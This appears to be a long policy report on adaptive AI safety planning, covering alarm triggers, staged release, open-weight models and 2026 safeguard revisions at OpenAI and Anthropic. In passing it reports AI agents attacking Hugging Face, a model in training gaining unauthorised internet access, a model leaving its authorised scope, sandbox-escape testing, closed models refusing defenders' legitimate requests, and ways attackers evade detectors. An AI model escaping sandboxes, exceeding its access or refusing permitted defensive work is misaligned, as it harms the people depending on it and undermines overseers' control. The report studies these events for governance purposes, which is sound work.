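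The choice of alarm also depends on false alarms. Suppose an unnecessary restriction adds 5 to the loss when the forecast holds. A sensitive alarm misses 3 percent of jumps and has a 30 percent chance of a false alarm. A less sensitive one misses 15 percent and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With the same odds, the less sensitive alarm has the lower expected loss, about 5.2 compared with 6.1. But its largest average regret is about 6.1, compared with 4.4 for the sensitive alarm and 5 for broad safeguards. The right alarm setting therefore depends on whether the decision rule minimizes expected loss or largest regret, and engineers can't choose it on technical grounds alone.

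### Vague, gamed or too late

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust triggers. People often agree on one because it is vague. If a plan promises stronger safeguards after "a significant increase in ability", a sales director and a security chief can both sign it while imagining very different increases. According to research cited in a 2024 review by Haasnoot and colleagues, American law allows agencies to write adaptive water management plans, but courts have rejected such plans for not specifying how they would meet the agencies' legal duties.

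The review suggests that planners who can't agree on a threshold might first agree on the order of the measures and leave the threshold ambiguous. That can let flood planning continue for years, but it is poor advice for a developer whose trigger may be five weeks away, because arguing about what the trigger means will use up the lead time.

A usable trigger specifies what is measured, who measures it, the threshold and the response. The response is easy to neglect. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff received an alert about agents using a message board, but it didn't trigger a pre-agreed response. A written rule to halt every similar test until staff understood the board would have made stopping the default.

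When a trigger is a precise number, managers may treat any result just below it as safe. The developer can reduce this risk by letting staff act earlier but requiring senior approval, with written reasons, to delay action once the trigger is reached.

Both attackers and insiders can game a trigger. Attackers who know about the cumulative-sum detector can keep their activity low enough to delay an alarm. With an alarm level of 30, the detector takes about 17 weeks on average to detect a rise from 50 to 55 accounts a week, compared with about six weeks for a rise to 60. Insiders can choose a measurement method that suits them, such as the weaker of the two harnesses that gave GPT-6 Astra such different scores. Fixing the test method in advance and paying outsiders to run it makes this harder.

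Using several signposts also helps, because an attacker or manager then has to influence all of them. But Haasnoot and colleagues warn that analysts must allow for correlation between signposts to avoid overconfidence. If the developer calculates three indicators from the same filter's log, an attacker who gets past the filter will make all three look reassuring.

The complaint that triggers come too late is the hardest to answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began their attack only three days after starting their message board. A committee that meets monthly couldn't have responded in that time, however good its signpost was. Threats like this need a response within minutes, such as automatically halting a test when an agent gains forbidden access, and staff have to build and rehearse that response beforehand.

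If a safeguard takes two years to build and the threat doubles every four months, the trigger must be set at 1.6 percent of the tolerable limit. A threat that small may be impossible to tell from ordinary fluctuations, and the threat may already exceed that level when it is first measured. TEPCO faced a similar problem in 2008 with a breakwater that would take four years to build. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that planners may have to decide before any signal appears when the lead time is long and the consequences of being late are severe. The assistant's developer would then have to start work on the safeguard now or not release the ability that would need it.

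## Irreversible choices, margins and recovery

A trigger can't warn of a threat that nobody is measuring. A developer can still prepare for such threats by avoiding choices it can't undo, building in more protection than it expects to need, and planning what to do once harm has begun.

### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose the AI assistant's developer has built a new model. The developer could publish the weights for everyone at once, which is irrevocable, or choose a staged release, giving the model to a small group first and to more people as evidence accumulates. The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher is better.

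| Plan | Model proves benign | Model proves harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full, irrevocable release | 10 | −40 |
| Staged release | 7 | −5 |

Staged release gives up 3 if the model is benign, because most users have to wait for it. If the model is harmful, staged release avoids a further 35 of damage, because the developer stops before most people have access. If p is the chance that the model is harmful, the average payoffs are:

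- Full release: 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p
- Staged release: 7(1 − p) − 5p = 7 − 12p

The two averages are equal when 38p = 3, so staged release is better on average when p is above about 8 percent. When p is 20 percent, full release averages 0 and staged release averages 4.6.

Option value is the extra value a plan gains when the planner can change course after learning more. Suppose the developer went through the same stages but had promised to complete them whatever happened. It would then lose 40 again if the model were harmful, so the option to stop is worth 35p, or 7 when p is 20 percent.

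The right to stop helps only if the developer learns about the harm in time. Let q be the chance that the early stages reveal it. If they don't, the developer proceeds to full release and loses 40. Staged release is better when p is above 3/(3 + 35q). This threshold is about 15 percent if the early stages reveal half of all harms and 46 percent if they reveal one in ten, but if they reveal none, staged release only delays full release.

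The choice of the first group therefore matters a great deal, because a few hundred friendly programmers may never ask the assistant for the things a jealous former partner would. But staged release has one advantage over a signpost, because the developer only has to notice that something has gone wrong and doesn't have to know beforehand what to measure.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible choice in AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer of a closed model, one with private weights, can act against misuse by detecting and disrupting it, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes all of these options.

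A release is only partly reversible even if the developer keeps the weights private. The developer can close an account but can't take back code the user has already copied. If someone steals the weights, the release becomes irrevocable.

The payoff of 10 should include the benefits of openness. AISI points out that people can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because no company can change or retire it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights.

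The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters of open models a strong example. The company tried to use closed models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. It used GLM instead, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to adapt.

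The critic is right about hospitals, but the example still shows that restricting a model can harm defenders. In the release example, that harm lowers the value of waiting. If staged release is worth 4 instead of 7 when the model is benign, the probability of danger above which staged release is the better choice rises from about 8 to about 15 percent.

Limiting access to vetted users is a compromise. The developer checks who someone is and why they need a dangerous ability, then switches off the relevant refusals for them. This would have worked for Hugging Face only if the checks had been finished before the attack, because there was no time for them once it began. Vetting also favours large organisations with security staff, since a small business such as a dental practice probably wouldn't apply until it had already lost its files.

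Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model on its own servers and watch how people use it. @IT reports that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, but that the reason has shifted from safety reviews to commercial decisions. A developer can still discover misuse during a commercial delay if somebody is looking for it.

The politics of open models also involve commercial interests. After the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models. One of them was Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on. A commercial interest doesn't make the letter wrong, but the number of signatures is weak evidence about the risk.

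### Margins and layers

A safety margin shrinks as a threat grows. If a threat doubles every D months, safeguards that can withstand k times the present threat will last

D × log₂(k) months

If a threat doubles every four months, a twofold safety margin lasts four months and a tenfold margin lasts about 13. Margins are most valuable when a system fails suddenly just beyond its limit, as Fukushima Daiichi did. But they only protect against more of the same threat. For example, a filter that recognises ten times as many ways of asking for ransomware will still let through a request for software to read a former partner's messages.

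Layers of different safeguards can cover more kinds of threat. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. Now add a 2 percent chance of some change that defeats all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance that they all fail becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1 percent

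That is about 21 times as high. The table shows what the developer could do about it.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a 2% common cause | 2.1% |
| Four, with a 2% common cause | 2.01% |
| Three that each fail 5% of the time, with a 2% common cause | 2.01% |
| Three, with a 1% common cause | 1.1% |

Halving the chance of the common cause nearly halves the danger, while adding a fourth safeguard or halving each one's failure rate barely reduces it. Testing before the change won't reveal the problem, because until then the three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another.

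A shifted threat is especially likely to cause this kind of failure because the developer usually designs all of its safeguards from the same threat model. A false assumption in that model affects every safeguard that relies on it, whereas an ordinary fault, such as a software bug in one filter, tends to affect only one. The assistant's refusal training, its filter and its account closures all depend on recognising a request for ransomware, and the filter also decides which accounts to close. None of the three would stop a man who wants to use the assistant to spy on his former partner.

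Attackers make shared failures more likely, because an attacker facing three safeguards will look for one trick that works on all of them. The best protection is to use safeguards with different assumptions. For example, an identity check doesn't depend on how a request is worded, and an hourly limit on the number of payments an agent can make doesn't depend on why it is making them. Similarly, an air-cooled generator at Fukushima Daiichi kept running because it didn't depend on the seawater pumps that the tsunami disabled.

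Adding safeguards can also create new ways to fail. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, applies Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems, separate failures combine in ways that designers didn't foresee. For example, one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. An extra alarm may only add more possible combinations. Such accidents spread when the system is also tightly coupled, meaning processes run fast and nobody can stop or isolate them. A university is complex too, but it has time to spare and other ways of getting things done, so its mistakes rarely spread. For the assistant's developer, a pause before large payments go through may therefore help more than another filter.

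### When free models catch up

Attackers can switch to a less protected model, and open models eventually become good enough for this. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and comparing their dates.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind closed models since January. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The web-browser maker Mozilla also estimated the gap from the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's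 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result for hacking skills, from 16 October.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
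| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have been catching up. They may since have fallen back. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that they have, because the two groups use different tests, but AISI warned that its own result couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

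A lag in months can also make the gap sound smaller than it is. The four-month lag Epoch AI reported corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts, which may serve a degraded version of an open model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

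The lag of open models behind closed ones also depends on when it is measured, and it is smallest on the day an open model is released. Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, put the release-day lag of major open models at roughly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a weak source because it summarizes another site's article. One of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

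When the lag is short, a delay in building safeguards can use up most of the time in which they would protect people. Suppose the assistant's developer releases a model with a dangerous new ability and takes three months to add a safeguard. The safeguard then protects people from that ability for one month if the lag is four months, and for four months if the lag is seven. A safeguard that is ready on release day protects them for the whole lag.

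It keeps some value after the lag ends. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla calls it open but says most people who have it can't run it. The best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points lower on one index than the best open model overall. But criminals can rent a large model. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models. The company that rents out the model can still refuse customers, so part of the protection then depends on the host instead of the developer.

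Defenders have until the lag ends to prepare, and some of their routines are too slow. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker that leaves weeks between publishing a fix and delivering it now gives attackers time to build an attack while users are still vulnerable.

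The spread of capability also weakens the case against publishing weights. If free models can already do the same harm, one more adds little. If this cuts both harmful payoffs in the release example to a fifth, from −40 to −8 and from −5 to −1, the dividing line rises from about 8 percent to about 30 percent. This argument holds for a developer that is behind the best open models in the dangerous ability. It doesn't apply to the first developer to publish a model with that ability. Similar scores on a general index also don't show that two models are equally dangerous.

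### A registry of responses

If prevention can't be perfect, plans have to cover its failure. Suppose safeguards stop 99 percent of serious attacks, and attackers make 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies neglect how developers, cloud companies, power operators and governments would act together after something went wrong. The policies cover what a developer will do before releasing a model, and some include firm commitments to withhold it. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, a case for which no existing policy has an explicit trigger or response.

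Mengesha blames incentives for the gap. Preparation benefits everyone a little, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation that Mengesha cites, players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay contributed too little to avoid it, even though they preferred to cooperate.

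Other dangerous fields have arrangements that AI lacks. The International Health Regulations require countries to report serious disease outbreaks within a set time. Nuclear operators share a standard scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue about words during an emergency.

The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry that a public authority would run. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. A company with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing. A company could also post a bond and lose it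 if it failed to act when the conditions set in its plan were met.

Comparing plans could reveal problems that no single organisation would notice. Suppose the assistant's developer plans to shut it down everywhere if it starts attacking other systems, while a hospital plans to use it to pass messages when the hospital's phones fail. Each plan is sensible alone, but an incident that took out the phones and triggered the shutdown would leave the hospital without phones or the assistant. Planning for a scenario like the attack on Hugging Face might also have led someone to ask whether closed models would help the victim.

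Mengesha admits several weaknesses. The scenarios may be too narrow, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Organisations may file plans they can't carry out or don't intend to, and then feel safer because a plan exists. Companies may push the panel to leave out threats that would cost them money, and officials may push it to add ones that would expand their powers.

False confidence seems the most serious of these problems, because a registry can only hold responses to scenarios somebody has thought of. Filing plans by consequence instead of cause would help, for example under "a widely used AI service has to stop within an hour". Bonds would be hard to enforce if companies wrote vague triggers.

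Nobody has tried the registry, so the evidence for it comes from analogies, which are mixed. Mengesha acknowledges that countries are less able to carry out the health regulations than their formal commitments imply, and takes this as a reason to start early. The smallest useful version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. That is little enough work to be worth trying, and an exercise is the best test of whether a filed plan can be carried out.

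### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson makes the more commercial argument that firms and countries that handle AI accidents well will gain more from AI in the long run than those that merely develop it first. In the paper's example, the runner-up in the race to advanced AI has accident costs 5 percent lower than the winner's and eventually overtakes it.

The result depends heavily on how much harm accidents do. Suppose AI brings benefits of 100 a year to both countries and the winner has a two-year head start. If accidents cancel out 90 of the winner's benefits each year, it gains 10 a year and the runner-up gains 14.5, so the runner-up catches up in about four and a half years. If accidents cancel out only 20, the gains are 80 and 81, and catching up takes 160 years. Resilience is therefore a decisive advantage only if AI does nearly as much harm as good. Jackson partly accepts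 this, saying that resilience matters less in the more favourable scenarios.

Jackson's practical advice doesn't depend on the race. Jackson recommends that firms limit what AI agents can access and how fast they can act, and that infrastructure operators keep ways to run without AI, even if those are less efficient. Data centres should be able to isolate one misbehaving system without cutting off every other customer. Local officials should find out before an emergency whether they have the legal power to disconnect one.

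These measures largely protect whoever pays for them, which makes Mengesha's problem of incentives less severe. A hospital that can work on paper for a day benefits even if no other hospital can. But Jackson also recalls a worry after the September 2001 attacks that firms would not invest in protection if a careless neighbour could still cause them to fail. Relying on self-interest is safer for backups than for joint plans.

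Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning about option value to national security. They argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous for the United States, and draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They want to keep as many long-term options open as possible, whatever course AI takes.

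### Catastrophes that allow no recovery

Planning for recovery does not help with a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. Mengesha and Jackson largely concede this. Mengesha says that prevention still dominates the expected-value calculation for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios and denies arguing against prevention.

A catastrophe that is irreversible once complete may still be stoppable while it is growing. An engineered disease, for example, has to spread from person to person, and Jackson argues that resilience would be critical in the first phase of such an outbreak, before other responses are available. If prevention fails 1 percent of the time and a response then stops half of the resulting disasters, the overall risk is 0.5 percent, the same as if prevention failed half as often. When prevention is already very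 good, improving the response may be the cheaper way to halve the risk.

This works only if there is time to respond. If a rogue AI has already spread too far to stop, as many participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise feared, the risk stays at 1 percent despite the response.

Expecting to recover can also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In the release example, a developer that expects others to contain the damage might put the loss from a harmful full release at 20 instead of 40. The dividing line then rises from about 8 to about 17 percent, and the developer may publish weights that it would have held back. That is a serious mistake if the expected response exists only on paper. A developer should reduce its estimate of the harm only for responses that people have rehearsed successfully, and shouldn't reduce it at all where the harm would be both fast and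 permanent.

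## How AI developers and regulators revise safeguards after release

An adaptive plan needs stated assumptions, signposts, triggers, agreed responses and someone responsible for acting. AI developers' safety policies already contain some of these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies share conditions for halting development, set times for testing, ways to check that the company follows its policy, and a procedure for updating it. Events in 2026 tested the policies of two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

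### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's policy uses a model's ability in a few dangerous fields as its signpost and sets two triggers, High and Critical capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release it.

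According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in several well-protected, real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. This assessment was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, but OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security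 requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and started a limited release two days later.

These steps resemble an adaptive plan. OpenAI had published the threshold and the response 16 months earlier, and it acted before it was certain. Waiting for the final rating would have meant another 25 days of work under weaker controls.

But OpenAI started its response late. It had to pause some of the work because the stricter controls were not yet in place everywhere, although the model might already have needed them. If such controls take six months to build, OpenAI needed to start in February, when it first treated a model as High. The framework would work better if it required OpenAI to start building the Critical safeguards once a model reaches High in a field.

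Everyone who makes decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works for the company or sits on its board. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The first version, from 2023, limited development and deployment by risk level, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk rating, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules depend on the company's judgement, but outsiders can more easily challenge a rating on a fixed scale.

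### Pauses that followed incidents

In mid-August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. It had also paused some reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not solely a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. That may be true, but the possible Critical rating came less than four weeks after the attack, so outsiders can't tell which of the two would have prompted the changes on its own.

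The cause of the next pause is clearer. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. None of its thresholds covered this event, because they measure a model's capabilities rather than its actions.

The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if the researchers who set up the task didn't include a way to stop it. This is an improvement, but it shortens only the last part of the lead time, between the order and the stop. A faster control would have made no difference in June, when on-call staff advised against stopping the agents' run.

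OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company's models now move from research to use by employees and then to release to customers, with a safety review before each move. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the sandboxes. OpenAI also says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

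Unlike setting a threshold, reviewing every model at every stage doesn't require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous. But the November statement says only that the internal safety group "may" review these decisions and that the board committee may oversee them, which doesn't oblige either to act. This could just be loose wording, but a binding plan would use "must".

### Anthropic's changing commitments

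Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched stronger safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, a revision in spring 2025 added that Anthropic would introduce new security measures before releasing a model if tests showed it could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons.

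In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because its testers thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. Its 2023 policy had also committed the company to defining level 4 by the time it reached level 3, but it had since dropped that commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined level 4 in the detail it had promised. Its policy at the time gave general ability thresholds for level 4 but not the "warning sign evaluations" that were meant to show a model approaching them.

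Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The website's main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic had not hidden the change, though a reader would have had to look hard for it. The missing part was substantive, because warning-sign evaluations would have provided an earlier trigger. OpenAI's framework also lacked such a trigger.

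Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. These can supply assumptions and signposts, but Anthropic's response now depends on how far behind its rivals are, and the pressure to continue is strongest when they are close.

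In August 2026, one of these risk reports raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the threat of AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents, including cyberattacks that its own models had carried out during tests. Risk reports are meant to revise estimates in response to evidence, but this rating has no number attached, so nobody can tell whether the danger rose by a tenth or tenfold. SC Media also does not mention any response that the higher rating required.

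Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised the standards it requires before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The Indian news agency IANS adds, in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, that the company had postponed some releases because the models fell short of its standards.

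Anthropic could pause without a pledge, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will. It promised to extend the delay if it was not "satisfied" with its progress by January. The promise includes a date and a response but no measurable standard for progress, and the company alone decides whether it is satisfied.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity | A threshold set in 2025, applied as a precaution |
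| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | A revision of the policy |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | A possible crossing of a threshold set in 2025 |
| August | Anthropic raises a risk rating | Incidents |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause and a rewritten framework | Partly the threshold, partly an incident |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical | A threshold set in 2025 |
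| September | OpenAI stops training and testing for 11 days | An incident |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests |
| November | Anthropic delays training | The company's own decision, with no stated trigger |

The three steps that clearly followed a trigger set in advance all concerned hacking ability, for which OpenAI had tests and a written threshold. The companies had no comparable trigger for unauthorised behaviour by the models and mostly reacted after it happened. A simple rule would be to stop all similar runs whenever an agent gains access that its task does not allow.

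### What reopens a safety case

Both companies could make their assumptions easier to check by writing safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For the AI assistant described earlier, the claim might be that a novice can't obtain working ransomware from it. The evidence might be a test in March in which 50 novices tried for a week and failed. The argument would be that the novices had the same skills and tools as the people the developer worries about.

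Suppose an outside programmer publishes a tool that runs and corrects the assistant's code. The March result is still true, but the testers did not have the tool, so the argument from that result to the claim no longer holds. The developer has to repeat the test with the tool. If somebody instead publishes a jailbreak that produces working ransomware, the claim itself is false, and the developer should repair the filter before testing anything else. Staff can tell these situations apart if the safety case records what each argument depends on.

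Keeping such a document current is hard because it rests on many assumptions. If a case has 30 independent assumptions and each has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given month, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. The developer would have to reopen the case in most months. This is manageable only if the developer knows which part of the case each assumption supports and can revise that part without redoing the rest.

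Some changes are also outside the control of the people who rely on the safety case. Many organisations build products on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A hospital could approve the assistant in March and be using a different model in April, with a safety case that describes the old one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that developers give customers a safety case for the model itself, which customers could build into their own. Developers do not currently do this. If its contract required notice of each update, the hospital would at least know when to test again.

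AI systems also often have no definite standard of correctness to meet, so developers argue that a system is no worse than what people already use, such as a web search or a human expert. This argument can get stronger or weaker while the system stays the same. If a rival releases a more dangerous model, the system adds less risk by comparison, and its developer can defend weaker safeguards without new evidence that they work.

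*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes software that updates a safety case automatically as test results and monitoring data arrive. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would check it, and a registry would keep each version. This would handle much of the clerical work. But a misleading measure, such as the blocked-request count discussed earlier, would be just as misleading in such a system.

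Automation could also produce an up-to-date safety case that nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written text can lead to a safety case that does not reflect what the people who sign it know. They want each decision-maker to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues worked through this method for a fictional robotics company and found that doing so improved the safety argument. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether the method would lead to better decisions.

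OpenAI now prepares safety cases before certain reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in September 2026 that earlier policies had focused on releasing finished models and that the company also had to examine what happens during development.

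A safety case for a training run has to rely on the sandbox and on a forecast of the model's abilities, because the finished model can't be tested yet. OpenAI tests its sandboxes with its strongest existing models, but the run may produce a stronger one. The safety case should therefore state the highest level of ability the sandbox is known to contain, and require staff to stop the run if the model exceeds it.

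### Two legal designs

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must explain in a report why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been materially undermined.

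OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit these rules and a California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a second-hand summary, OpenAI commits to reviewing the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revising a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. When it announced the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach.

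The code calls for stated assumptions and includes a trigger for reassessment, although "materially" is open to interpretation. The six-month limit is too long to be the main protection, because a threat that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in that time. The trigger leads only to another assessment and does not specify what the developer must do if the results are bad.

US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency explained how it applies to AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes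 without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Suppose a company sells software that warns hospitals about sepsis. Its plan might let it retrain the software every six months on data from recent patients and release the new version only if that version misses no more than 15 percent of cases in a fixed test. The plan would handle slow drift well, but it would not let the company add a warning for kidney failure. It would also have been little help in the first weeks of COVID-19, when nobody yet had confirmed diagnoses to retrain on.

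| Question | EU code | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer state in advance? | When its reasons for accepting a risk would fail | Which changes it will make and how it will test them |
| What happens when conditions change? | It assesses the risk again | It makes the approved change if the test allows |
| What is left open? | The response | Changes that nobody planned |

The two designs could work together for the AI assistant. Its developer needs to patch the filter daily, and a new assessment for each patch would give attackers more time. A regulator could approve daily patches in advance, provided each one passes a fixed set of tests. Connecting the assistant to email would fall outside that approval and require a full assessment. The FDA's approach is harder to apply to the assistant as a whole, because a sepsis alert performs one task and has a measurable error rate, whereas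 people use the assistant for thousands of tasks.

### Promises that a company can revise

Developers need the freedom to change their policies, but that freedom also lets them weaken those policies under pressure. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so a developer that waits for well-founded rules will have none when it needs them. He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He suggests that critics should focus less on how rigorous the commitments are and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies list open questions and eventually answer them.

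OpenAI's categories support the argument for allowing revisions. The 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy only as a subject for research, and if OpenAI could not revise the framework, it would still be listed that way after July 2026. Making a bad rule permanent would not have protected anyone at Hugging Face either.

Critics reply that frequent revision is not an improvement if it weakens the rules. Over several revisions of its policy, Anthropic dropped both its promise to define level 4 in detail and its pledge to pause. Critics also consider competition a poor excuse for these changes, because it was foreseeable in 2023 that rivals would catch up. They argue that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing hurts the company, so a company that drops the pledge at that point has given the public very little.

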